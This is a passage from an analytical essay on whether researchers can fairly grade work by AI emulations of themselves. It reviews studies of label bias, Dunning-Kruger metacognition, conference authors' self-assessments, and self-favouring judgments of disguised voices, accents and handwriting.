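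However, how much someone edits a text only indirectly shows what they think of it. Hazra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke on academic writing, in which evaluators favoured texts labelled as human over identical ones labelled as AI-generated. So the smaller effect in Hazra and colleagues' study may be due to the task as well as the participants' expertise.

In all of these experiments, people judged texts that had nothing to do with them. A researcher judging her own emulation has more reason to be hostile, because it could replace her or make her ideas seem easy to reproduce. Joshi and Vogel note that people who write together can become territorial when they fear losing ownership of the text, so a researcher who feels strongly that an argument is hers might also object to a model using it and grade the memo down. No published experiment appears to have tested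 whether people resent copies of themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest example from real research. The study gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had already submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

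Kirgis and colleagues point out that these grades could be biased because the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and because they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. That preference would be an egocentric bias, and it could have lowered the papers' grades while raising the reviewers' opinion of some ideas in them. Both reviewers said the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches. That judgment may be fair, since they had worked on the questions for months, but people also naturally find an idea reasonable if they once had it themselves.

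The rejections were probably right. One AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. It mostly returned a "weak reject", so it was more lenient than the authors. Perhaps the authors were biased against the papers or understood the flaws better. The AI reviewer might also have rejected good papers, so it is an imperfect check. But both papers broke the conference's page limit, and one concluded from a few failed experiments that no useful signal existed. Bias has little effect on the verdict when a paper is this poor, though it would matter more for a borderline paper.

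For a similar reason, the study can't show how researchers would treat emulations of themselves. The agents were general-purpose models that hadn't learned from the authors' writings and didn't work in the authors' names. The authors also didn't grade another human team's attempt at the same question, so we can't tell how much of their severity was specific to AI.

For an emulation, the label effect has at least two parts. A researcher who reads "your emulation wrote this" learns that an AI wrote the memo and that the AI imitates her. In the formula for her grade, the label effect can be written as

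$$\lambda = a + b$$

where $a$ is the effect of learning that the author is an AI, and $b$ is the effect of learning that the AI imitates her. The experiment with swapped labels suggests that $a$ is negative for many people, though perhaps close to zero for some experts. The value of $b$ could be positive if she helped to build the emulation or has a reputation tied to it, and negative if she resents it.

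Whether she seems biased towards her emulation also depends on what she compares it with. Suppose $a$ is −1 and $b$ is +0.5, and she grades three equally good memos with their sources shown. Her emulation's memo gets half a point less than a colleague's, but half a point more than one from the same underlying model without her writings, since both AI memos lose a point for being AI-made. If three months of tuning had raised $b$ to 2, her emulation's memo would score higher than both others. A laboratory that wants to correct her open grades would need to know her values of $a$ and $b$, because without them it can't tell whether to add or subtract points.

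## How well can researchers judge their own competence?

Even if a laboratory could correct a researcher's grades for the label effect, the grades would still depend on how well she can tell good research from bad and on her opinion of herself. If she thinks her own work is excellent, she will expect a faithful copy of her to do excellent work too, so a researcher who overrates herself will probably overrate her emulation.

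Metacognition is psychologists' term for judging one's own knowledge and performance. The best-known claim about it, the Dunning-Kruger effect, is that people who are bad at something tend not to realise how bad they are.

### Unskilled and unaware

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that in many fields people need the same skill to recognise a right answer as to produce one. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will write sentences that break it and see nothing wrong when she rereads them. Since people usually give the answer that seems best to them, a person who can't see her mistakes will assume she has done well.

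The argument doesn't apply to every skill. A basketball coach can understand the game well and still know that he can't dunk. The argument also applies only when people know enough to come up with an answer that seems plausible, and hardly anyone who doesn't know Slovenian thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs. But it should apply to most conceptual research, where constructing an argument and checking one take much the same knowledge.

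Kruger and Dunning tested the idea on Cornell undergraduates in four studies. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored each student by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other studies used logical reasoning questions, grammar questions, and puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The students then estimated their own percentile, where 50 is average and 99 is the top. The table shows the results for the lowest-scoring quarter of students in each study.

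| Test | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile for ability | Estimated percentile for test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jokes (65 students) | 12 | 58 | Not asked |
| Logical reasoning (45 students) | 12 | 68 | 62 |
| Grammar (84 students) | 10 | 67 | 61 |
| Card puzzles (140 students) | 13 | 55 | 53 |

These students misjudged their own scores as well as other people's. In the last study, they thought they had solved an average of 5.5 of the ten puzzles, but they had solved 0.3.

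The best students made a smaller mistake in the other direction. In the grammar study, the top quarter scored at the 89th percentile but guessed the 70th, although they estimated their raw scores quite accurately. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had overestimated everyone else. A few weeks later, the top and bottom quarters graded tests by five other students. The top quarter then raised their estimates of their own percentile, but the bottom quarter, who had seen the same range of better and worse tests, didn't lower theirs.

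Poor performers seem to be mostly sincere when they overestimate how well they did. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) tested whether they were hiding what they knew by offering people incentives to estimate their results accurately. In the three studies with incentives, the bottom quarter still overestimated their percentile by between 45 and 53 points, compared with 46 points in a study of a real course exam with no such incentive. Asking a researcher to grade her emulation honestly, or paying her to, may therefore not help much.

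### How much of the pattern is statistical?

Critics have argued that the same results could appear even if weak and strong students judged themselves equally well. Ehrlinger and colleagues attribute the best-known version of this objection to Krueger and Mueller (2002). It explains the results as a combination of regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to think they are above average.

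Suppose, for example, that a class is divided into quarters by test score, so that the quarters' average percentiles are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. If the students have no idea how they did and all guess the 50th percentile, the bottom quarter overestimate themselves by 37.5 points on average and the top quarter underestimate themselves by the same amount. This is complete regression to the mean, in which students with extreme results err toward the middle because their guesses are unrelated to their results.

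Now add the better-than-average effect by having everyone guess 66, which was the average guess in the joke study. The bottom quarter's error grows to 53.5 points and the top quarter's shrinks to 21.5. Finally, give everyone the same small amount of insight, so that a student's guess rises by one point for every five points of actual percentile:

$$\text{guess} = 66 + 0.2 \times (\text{actual} - 50)$$

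| Quarter of the class | Actual percentile | Guess | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | 12.5 | 58.5 | +46 |
| Second | 37.5 | 63.5 | +26 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.5 | +6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 73.5 | −14 |

The bottom quarter in the joke study scored at the 12th percentile and guessed the 58th, almost exactly as in this table. Yet every student in the table follows the same rule, and the weak ones have no special deficit. Kruger and Dunning had replied that regression couldn't explain why the bottom quarter misjudged themselves nearly four times as badly as the top quarter did. Regression alone can't explain it, but when everyone also guesses too high, the bottom quarter's error is more than three times the top quarter's.

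Krueger and Mueller also pointed out that some students land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck, so their guesses may be closer to their real ability than to their score. Ehrlinger and colleagues corrected the exam results for this, using students' scores on a second exam to estimate the role of luck. The bottom quarter's overestimate, about 49 points by this method, fell by only about 5 points. Luck in the test therefore explains little of the error, but the correction doesn't answer the rest of the objection. The example above involves no luck, and the pattern still appears because students' guesses barely depend on their ability.

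Meeran, Goodwin and Yalabik (2016), in *A parsimonious explanation of observed biases when forecasting one's own performance*, suggest why guesses might vary so little. They asked students at the University of Bath to forecast their marks on six multiple-choice tests. The forecasts fitted a simple process in which students start from a typical mark of about 72% and adjust too little for their own ability. A student who forecast this way would make the familiar error even if she knew exactly how able she was. Meeran and colleagues also cite a study in which poor performers were less confident in their forecasts, which suggests they had some idea of their limitations.

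Two of Kruger and Dunning's results are harder to explain in this way. In one, students graded other people's grammar tests. The grades given by the top quarter correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and those given by the bottom quarter at 0.37. The students weren't estimating their own percentile, so a general tendency to think well of oneself can't explain the difference. Its size is uncertain because one group had 17 students and the other 19, but people who know less grammar are probably worse at marking it.

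The other result comes from the card puzzles, where half the students received a short lesson in the relevant logic after the test. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among students from the bottom quarter, those who had taken the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. These trained students also lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the lesson didn't change anyone's score.

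These results support the claim that a person who lacks the knowledge to answer a question correctly also lacks it when she checks the answer. This is narrower than the popular idea that incompetent people are especially deluded, and it could be true even if strong and weak performers were equally bad at guessing their rank. It is also the claim that matters most for grading an emulation, because the researcher has to judge particular arguments rather than her own rank in her field.

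### Better than average at easy tasks, worse at hard ones

The better-than-average effect appears in professionals as well as students. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work, and another in which 42% of engineers at one company put their own work in the top 5%.

Vanity and vague standards could both lead researchers to rate themselves above average. Kruger and Dunning mention that people tend to define ambiguous abilities in ways that favour their own strengths. One researcher might think good alignment research consists of precise definitions, while another might care most about whether an idea leads to an experiment. Each could sincerely conclude that she is above average and be right by her own standard. That standard would probably also favour an emulation trained on her work.

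But people tend to rate themselves below average at some things, such as juggling and coping with the death of a loved one. Moore and Small, in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (2007), attribute both above-average and below-average self-ratings to people usually knowing more about themselves than about others. After an easy test, a student knows she did well but has less evidence about her classmates, so she assumes they did less well and concludes that she is above average. After a hard test, the same reasoning leads her to conclude that she is below average, and neither conclusion depends on a wish to flatter herself.

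Suppose a student expects a typical score of 5 out of 10 on a test. The test is very hard, and everyone in her class scores 2. She knows she struggled, so she lowers her estimate of her own score to 3. She knows less about how the others did, so she lowers her estimate of their scores only to 4. She now thinks she did worse than average, but she still overestimates her own score. Moore and Small report both patterns in all three of their experiments. They also found that people misjudged how they compared with others by less when they had better information about others' performance.

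Alignment research is hard, so a researcher could believe that most of her colleagues would do better and still greatly overestimate the chance that her own solution is right. Her modesty would not protect a laboratory that wanted to use her emulation's argument that an AI system is safe, because the laboratory needs to know whether the argument is correct, not whether it is better than a colleague's.

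Experience and feedback don't always correct such errors. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of 3,088 tournament chess players, who get unusually good feedback because chess organisations rate them publicly and update the ratings as they win and lose. About 60% said their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as said it was too high. Average players expected to win six out of ten games against someone with the same rating, and weaker players expected to win even more.

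Some of these players might have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later at least 90% of the overconfident ones still hadn't reached the rating they thought they deserved. Researchers get much less feedback than chess players, and it is much less precise. A paper on a conceptual question might get three reviews that disagree, and nobody may ever find out whether its main argument was sound.

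### What authors think of their own papers

In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) report a large survey of people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They asked respondents to estimate the probability that each of their papers would be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions that year.

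Authors' estimates of the chance that the conference would accept their paper were quite accurate up to 35%. Above that, the estimates were unrelated to acceptance, so authors who were nearly certain of success did no better than authors who thought their chances were about even. More than 5% of the estimates were 100%.

Senior authors predicted whether their own papers would be accepted only slightly better than less senior authors did. Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared difference from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. The most senior authors, whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, averaged 0.33. Authors who were ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36, and the difference could be due to chance. Although the senior authors knew the review process well, they would have scored better, about 0.19, by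 giving the acceptance rate of 25% for every paper.

When the conference had two separate committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on 23% of them. But random decisions alone would have made authors' forecasts too low about as often as too high, so the unreliability of peer review doesn't explain this optimism.

There are other reasons to be careful with the result. Rastogi and colleagues received estimates for only 26.7% of possible author-paper pairs, and some authors may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers. The question was also about acceptance rather than quality, and an author could correctly judge her paper to be good but wrongly expect reviewers to agree.

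The authors did better at comparing their own papers with one another. Those with several submissions ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The 66% figure is hard to judge because the conference's decisions aren't a reliable measure of quality. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that objective ranking may be impossible, since even the people who know the papers best disagree this much. At the least, one researcher's ranking of ten memos would partly reflect her own taste.

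### A ranking can be useful when the scores are not

An experiment at another machine learning conference, ICML, supports the idea that authors can rank their own papers usefully. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. The papers that authors ranked highest averaged a review score of 4.80 out of 10, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The conference accepted about 38% of the highest-ranked papers and 26% of the lowest-ranked ones.

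For 42.2% of the authors, the paper they ranked lowest received a review score at least as high as the one they ranked highest. The authors had estimated the probability of this at 36.6% on average, so they were only slightly too confident about their rankings, whereas the NeurIPS authors were far too confident about getting papers accepted. These were different people answering different questions, but we would expect this contrast if authors overrate all their papers by a similar amount, since that would not change their order.

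A ranking also makes exaggeration harder, since an author can't put all her papers first. Su and colleagues used the rankings to adjust the reviewers' scores with a method called the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's order. Suppose reviewers give papers A, B, C and D scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks them A, C, B, D. The method gives B and C their average score, 5.5, and leaves A and D unchanged.

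To test this, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score, and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by between 19% and 23%, depending on how they combined the rankings of several authors. Some of the improvement may have come from averaging itself. Single reviews are so noisy that moving an author's scores closer together could reduce the error even if her ranking contained little information. Repeating the test with random rankings would measure this effect. ICML has since announced, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, that it will ask authors to rank their submissions and will compute adjusted scores from the rankings.

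*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) also compared researchers' rankings of their own papers with later citations, following 1,527 papers for 16 months. Authors' highest-ranked papers received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as their lowest-ranked papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, but five were ranked last by at least one, so the rankings missed some very influential work.

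Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. They sorted each author's papers by the author's ranking and by the reviewers' final scores, and the table shows the average number of citations for each method.

| Papers | Author's highest | Author's lowest | Reviewers' highest | Reviewers' lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
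| Accepted | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The comparison for accepted papers depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored lower than the authors' other submissions. If that paper counts once among the 280 authors compared, leaving it out would reduce the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and increase the gap for review scores from 8 to about 11, so the authors' advantage would disappear. The paper doesn't affect the result for rejected papers, where the authors did much better than the reviewers.

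Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and authors can influence them, for example by giving more talks about the paper they like best or following it up with more work. The result held when Su and colleagues controlled for self-citations and early posting online, but those controls can't capture every way of promoting a paper.

This suggests asking a researcher to rank her emulation's memos instead of scoring them. If she scores ten of them between 7 and 9, the laboratory might learn which to read first, but it shouldn't conclude that any of them is good.

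Her ranking might still be less informative than authors' rankings of their own papers. An author remembers which experiment worked only on the third attempt and which step of a proof she never felt sure about. A researcher reading her emulation's memo knows none of this, because she wasn't there when the emulation produced it. She may know the subject as well as an author does, but she has only the text to go on, like any other reviewer.

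### Errors the researcher shares with her emulation

The problem is worse if the emulation has learned the researcher's mistakes. Suppose an emulation produces 100 conclusions, 60 right and 40 wrong. Thirty of the wrong ones are mistakes the researcher also makes, such as believing that a certain test reliably detects deception when it doesn't, and the other 10 are mistakes she wouldn't make. Assume she approves every conclusion she agrees with, including all 60 right ones.

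She then approves the 60 right conclusions and the 30 mistakes she shares. She has caught 10 mistakes and rejected nothing that was right, so from her point of view the review has gone very well. But it has raised the share of right conclusions only from 60% to 67% (60 of 90).

Hiding the source makes no difference to this result, because she approves conclusions that match her honest beliefs about the subject, and some of those beliefs are false. She would approve the same 90 conclusions if the laboratory told her that they came from her emulation, a colleague or a stranger. The mistake doesn't require vanity or a feeling of ownership, and it doesn't come from a special preference for work that resembles her own, which is a separate question.

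A colleague with different false beliefs would do better, even if she were no more competent overall. Suppose she also agrees with all 60 right conclusions but shares only 12 of the 40 mistakes. She would approve 72 conclusions, 83% of them right.

The researcher's approval can also mislead developers who use it to choose between versions of an emulation. Suppose they build two new versions. One is more faithful and makes all 40 of her mistakes. The other is the original emulation with 15 of the 30 mistakes it shared with her corrected. She rejects those 15 corrected conclusions because they contradict what she believes.

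| Version | Right, out of 100 | Approved by the researcher | Share of approved conclusions that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First emulation | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| More faithful version | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Version that corrects 15 of her mistakes | 75 | 75 | 80% |

The more faithful version gets the highest approval but is right no more often, while the corrected version, the best of the three, gets the lowest. Developers who trained the emulation to win her approval would be training it to keep her mistakes. But her approval works well here as a measure of fidelity, since it rises when the emulation agrees with her more often.

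Kruger and Dunning's argument explains why a researcher is badly placed to find the mistakes she shares with her emulation. The emulation repeats them from her writings, and she made them there because she lacked the knowledge that would have shown her the problem. Unless she has learned it since, she still lacks it when she reads the emulation's memo. This would be true of the best researcher in the field as well as the worst, though the best would have fewer mistakes to pass on.

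The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because good reviewers judge the argument as well as the conclusion. A researcher might notice a bad step in a memo even though she accepts its conclusion. Seeing her own reasoning written out could help, especially if she had never written it out herself. If she caught 10 of the 30 shared mistakes this way, she would approve 80 conclusions, 75% of which would be right.

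A researcher could also change her mind when someone else points out a mistake. In Rastogi and colleagues' survey, about half of the responses from authors who had seen their reviews said that their opinion of their own paper had changed. But even for rejected papers, more than 30% of the responses said that the reviews had raised the author's opinion of the paper.

The laboratory can't tell from a researcher's approvals alone how many mistakes she and her emulation share. If she approves 90 of its 100 conclusions, it might be right about all 90, or it might be right about 60 and share her mistakes on the other 30. To distinguish these cases, the laboratory needs evidence that doesn't depend on her beliefs, such as a comparison of her verdicts with answers that are already known.

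## What does hiding the author remove, and what does it leave?

A laboratory could at least hide which memos the researcher's emulation wrote. This should remove the label effect, which an experimenter can measure by changing only the name on a piece of work. The experimenter can measure the remaining bias by removing the names and comparing how people grade their own work with how they grade other people's.

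Psychologists have made both comparisons, though they asked people to judge character, accents, voices and handwriting, not research.

### The same figures under two names

In *The "Better Than Myself Effect"*, Alicke, Vredenburg, Hiatt and colleagues (2001) asked participants how often they behaved in a certain way when they had the chance, for example what percentage of the time they were cooperative. Participants then rated themselves on the trait using these estimates. About six weeks later, each participant rated the average person using her own earlier estimates, which she was told were averages of her peers' answers.

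People consistently rated themselves higher than the average person, but they would have rated both the same if they had judged only the figures. Suppose a student says she cooperates 80% of the time and rates herself 8 out of 10. Six weeks later she reads that her peers cooperate 80% of the time, and she gives the average peer a 7. The behaviour is the same, so she has taken off a point because she thinks it is someone else's.

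In another study, Alicke and colleagues found that people didn't raise their own estimates after learning that everyone else reported the same figures. The effect also appeared when participants rated one randomly chosen peer, so it doesn't depend on people feeling ungenerous towards a vague "average person". In a final study, people described their own behaviour in words, then read similar descriptions by a random peer, and still rated themselves more favourably.

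These studies don't perfectly isolate the effect of the name. The student remembers some of the occasions behind her 80%, including times when she had a good excuse for not cooperating, but she knows nothing like that about her peers. So her higher rating might come partly from extra information, although she would probably remember her excuses better than her lapses.

*The better-than-my-average effect* (Williams and Gilovich, 2012) tested whether people think their own best performances show what they are really like, but judge other people by their average ones. Participants were more likely to believe that their own most attractive photographs showed their typical appearance than to believe the same of other people's. Someone who thinks this way could treat 80% as an underestimate of her own character but a fair summary of a stranger's.

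A researcher grading a signed memo from her emulation might excuse it for leaving out an obvious control experiment. She knows that her best papers include such controls, so she treats the omission as something she would have fixed in the next draft. If a colleague's name were on the memo, she would call the omission a mistake. With no name on it, she has to grade the memo as it stands.

Hiding the author also keeps graders from relying on an opinion they already hold about that author. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people watched videos of themselves but didn't use them to rate their own personality more accurately, even when they were paid for accuracy and asked to take an outside observer's view. After giving a short speech, people did seem to use the video to judge how anxious they had been at that moment. The article suggests that they were reluctant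 to change their general view of themselves. In the same way, a researcher who knows that her emulation wrote a memo might see that one paragraph is weak without lowering her opinion of the emulation.

So blind review should remove a real bias, though not necessarily a large one, and it might leave another that comes from the content. *Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues* reports an experiment that separated the effect of the label "self" from the effect of hearing one's own voice. Participants had to say whether a voice matched the label on the screen, which was "self", "friend" or "stranger". For some of them, the experimenters assigned the participant's own voice to "friend" or "stranger" and a different voice to "self".

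People were more accurate with their own voice whatever its label. When their own voice was labelled "stranger", for example, they were better at rejecting wrong labels for it than for the voice labelled "self", by about 0.7 standard deviations. But the experiment measured speed and accuracy, and people can process a voice quickly without thinking it is a good one. The label was also just a rule for the task, while a label saying that a memo comes from one's own emulation would mean much more.

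### An accent disguised as a stranger's

The best evidence on what bias remains when the author is hidden comes from an experiment on foreign accents, *My English sounds better than yours* (Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch, 2020). The paper opens with a television advertisement in which a German coastguard confuses "think" with "sink". Germans find it funny too, although many of them make the same mistake. The researchers suspected that language learners hear their own accent as better than it is. They couldn't test this by asking learners to grade themselves openly, because the grades might be raised by vanity or lowered by modesty.

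Researchers recorded 24 women reading 60 simple English sentences. All were native German speakers and current or former students at the University of Munich. The researchers then used software to lower the pitch and resonances of the recordings until each voice sounded like a man's. This disguised the speaker but kept her accent, including the rhythm of her speech.

Four to eight weeks later, each woman came back and graded 240 of the disguised recordings in random order. Sixty were her own, and the rest came from three other women. For each one, she answered "how well is the sentence pronounced?" on a scale from 1 (best) to 6, as in German schools. Afterwards she heard some of the recordings again and said how much each one sounded like her.

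| Disguised voice | Average grade for pronunciation (1 is best) | Likeness to the grader's own voice (1 is most alike) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grader's own | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| Another woman's | 2.59 | 3.25 |

The women graded their own pronunciation half a mark better than other people's. Their own pronunciation can't have been better on average, because all the women in a group graded the same four voices. Mitterer and colleagues had trained listeners rank all 24 speakers, then formed groups of four with one speaker from each quarter of the ranking. Each voice was therefore "own" for one grader and "other" for three, so any real difference in skill cancels out.

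Half a mark was also about the difference in grades between one quarter of the ranking and the next, so a woman of average skill would think she spoke better English than three out of four of her peers. With 24 participants, the half-mark figure is uncertain, but the reported test implies a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 marks.

The women judged other people's pronunciation well. Eighteen of them ranked the three other speakers in the same order as the trained listeners, and the remaining six only swapped two adjacent speakers. Yet they were still too generous to themselves, so Kruger and Dunning's explanation, that people overrate themselves because they can't tell good work from bad, would need some adjustment here. Testing a researcher on her colleagues' memos would therefore not show whether she can grade her own emulation's memos fairly.

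Half a mark is a tenth of the range from 1 to 6, so an equally large bias would be one point on the 0-to-10 scale from the earlier example of unsigned memos. Suppose a colleague's memo deserves a 7 and the emulation's a 6.5. If the researcher favored the emulation's memo as much as the women favored their own recordings, she would give it 7.5 and rank it first.

### Did the disguise work?

Only three of the 24 women said they had recognised their own voice, and one of those three thought that every recording in the likeness task was hers. Excluding all three did not change the half-mark gap. The disguise worked well by the usual standard of blind review, which is that the reviewer can't say whose work she is reading.

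But the likeness ratings show that the women could hear something of themselves in the recordings, at least when asked to listen for it. A woman might have noticed a familiar way of stressing a word without concluding that she was the speaker. If this affected her grades, they would still include a small label effect along with the resemblance effect.

The likeness ratings might also have been biased, because the women gave them after grading the accents. A woman who had graded a voice's pronunciation as good might have been more willing to say it sounded like her. *'Magic cosmetic fillers'*, a study of how people recognise their own faces, describes an experiment by Epley and Whitchurch in which participants were more likely to recognise their own face when it had been made more attractive. A researcher who has to guess which memos came from her emulation might likewise pick the ones she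 thinks are good.

### Other speakers who sound like the grader

Mitterer and colleagues also found that the women tended to give better grades to other speakers whose voices they found more like their own. Each extra point of similarity on the six-point scale went with a pronunciation grade about 0.27 marks better. The analysis allowed for differences between the speakers, so the result doesn't simply mean that everybody thought the good speakers sounded like them.

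They found no such relationship for the women's own voices. A woman who heard little of herself in her disguised voice graded it about as generously as one who heard a lot. People may favour an accent like their own without needing to notice the likeness. However, each woman had only one voice of her own, so this null result is based on just 24 ratings, most of which were probably close together. A modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

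By a rough calculation, likeness could explain about two thirds of the gap that Mitterer and colleagues found. The women rated their own voices 1.25 points more alike than other people's, and if each point is worth 0.27 marks, this would produce a gap of about 0.34 marks. But the calculation assumes that likeness causes better grades and works the same way for everyone's voice, and the null result for the women's own voices is some evidence against this.

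The women might also have been missing errors rather than favouring a familiar accent. A woman who says "sink" for "think" and can't hear the difference won't mark herself down for it. She also won't mark down other speakers who make the same mistake, and they will tend to sound like her. This is the problem of shared errors from the previous section, and it would produce both results without any liking for her own accent. Mitterer and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which familiarity or easier understanding made the women more generous.

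A researcher who likes a memo because it uses her favourite framework will overrate it even when it contains no mistakes, whereas one who only misses errors that she shares with the memo will grade an error-free memo correctly. An experimenter could tell the two mechanisms apart by giving a researcher two sound memos, one in her own framework and one in somebody else's. The accent experiment had no equivalent test, because a speaker's typical errors are part of her accent.

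Mitterer and colleagues conclude that learners may need outside feedback from teachers or software. They also mention research suggesting that learners benefit more from hearing a corrected version of their own speech than from hearing a native speaker, perhaps because their errors are easier to notice when everything else sounds familiar. If the same were true of researchers, an emulation that argued like the researcher but corrected some of her mistakes could help her find them. But she would have to compare its argument with hers carefully, and if she graded it quickly, she might only record that she disagreed.

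### Familiarity or self-regard?

A researcher might prefer her own unsigned work because it is familiar, which would be an egocentric bias. Or she might half-notice that it is hers and like it for that reason, which would be a self-serving bias even though she couldn't say whose work it was. Studies in which people rate the attractiveness of their own voices give some evidence about which explanation is right.

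Hughes and Harrison, in *I like my voice better* (2013), had 80 men and women rate the attractiveness of recorded voices without telling them that their own was included. Participants rated their own voices higher than other people rated those voices, and higher than they rated everyone else's. A participant who rates all voices generously could produce the first result, and one whose voice really is nicer could produce the second, but neither explanation accounts for both.

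Hughes and Harrison call this implicit egotism, the tendency to favour things connected with oneself without realising why. For example, people tend to like the letters in their own names more than other people like those letters.

Hughes and Harrison's participants may have recognised their own voices, however. Newswise's *Hate the sound of your voice*, a press release from Hughes's college, says that people rated their own voices "unknowingly", but Hughes and Harrison apparently didn't disguise the recordings. In *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination*, participants identified undisguised recordings of themselves 79% of the time. They mistook a familiar person's voice for their own 17% of the time and a stranger's 13% of the time. They were listening for their own voices, so people who don't expect to hear themselves might notice less often. Still, some of Hughes and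 Harrison's participants probably knew, which makes their study weaker evidence about blind grading than the accent experiment.

*One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices* (2019) replicated both of Hughes and Harrison's results, using recordings of numbers, vowels and words. In a second experiment, participants rated unaltered and altered recordings of their own voice. They thought the unaltered recording and versions 10 decibels louder or quieter were more attractive, and sounded more like them, than versions whose pitch was 20 hertz higher or lower.

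If this pattern extends to research, a researcher would grade a close copy of her work almost as generously as the original, and a distant copy less generously. Developers who improved an emulation's fidelity would then also increase the bias in her grades. But changing the pitch of a recording could make it sound slightly worse to anyone. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to show that the change lowers strangers' ratings of the same recordings less than it lowers the speaker's.

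*Mechanism underlying the self-enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation* (2020) tried to separate familiarity from self-regard by having participants rate a friend's voice as well as their own and some strangers'. Participants favoured their own voice even when they didn't recognise it, but favoured the friend's only when they recognised it. If familiarity were enough, they should have favoured the friend's voice without recognising it too.

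The participants also did a task that measured how readily they associated good things with themselves. Those with a stronger association favoured their own voices more, but they didn't favour their friend's voice more. The study concludes that familiarity and a positive view of oneself both contribute, and that the positive view could influence people without their being aware of it.

This is the most direct evidence that hiding the author doesn't necessarily remove self-serving bias. But people have heard their own voice far more than any friend's, and those who didn't recognise the friend's voice may have been the ones who knew it least. Familiarity could therefore explain why people favoured only their own voice when they recognised neither. It doesn't explain the link with self-regard as easily, but that link is only a correlation.

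Many people dislike hearing recordings of themselves, which seems to contradict these results. Kimura and Yotsumoto (2018), in *Auditory traits of "own voice"*, compare this with the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. A recording lacks some of what a speaker hears when she talks, so it sounds like her and yet wrong. In their study, people chose among filtered versions of a recording and differed a great deal over which sounded most like their own voice.

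Both findings could be right if people feel discomfort because they know the voice is their own and compare it with the voice they expected. An emulation that almost captured a researcher's way of thinking could cause the same discomfort. Hiding the source would then remove a reason for harshness, and she might like an unsigned memo more than the same memo with her emulation's name on it. Going by these studies alone, this is only a guess.

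### Handwriting and half-recognition

Psychologists have known about this kind of favouritism since at least the 1930s, when Werner Wolff collected samples of people's voices, handwriting and other forms of expression. He later asked the same people to describe the person behind each sample, and included their own samples, which they often didn't recognise. They tended to describe the person behind an unrecognised sample more favourably when it was their own. Some of these self-descriptions were harsh, though, and Wolff thought that unrecognised self-judgments revealed more inner tension than judgments of other people did.

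Wippler-De Bruin (1972), in *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "wolff-phenomenon"*, reviewed this work and did her own experiments with distorted handwriting. She found that the effect didn't depend on the techniques earlier researchers had used, and she compared three explanations for it.

Wolff's own explanation was psychoanalytic. He thought people repressed the recognition of their own work and projected onto it an image of who they wished to be. Wippler-De Bruin finds this explanation the least satisfactory, because repression is supposed to be a response to something painful, so it is an odd source of flattering judgments. A behaviourist explanation is that judging one unfamiliar sample after another makes people slightly insecure. Their own sample feels familiar, though they don't know why, and they judge it kindly because the familiarity is a relief.

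Huntley, another early researcher, thought that people were protecting their self-esteem and could do so automatically, without being aware of it. On his account, people judge their own work most favourably when they partly recognise it, because that is when their self-esteem is most threatened. When they fully recognise it, they hold back for fear of seeming pretentious.

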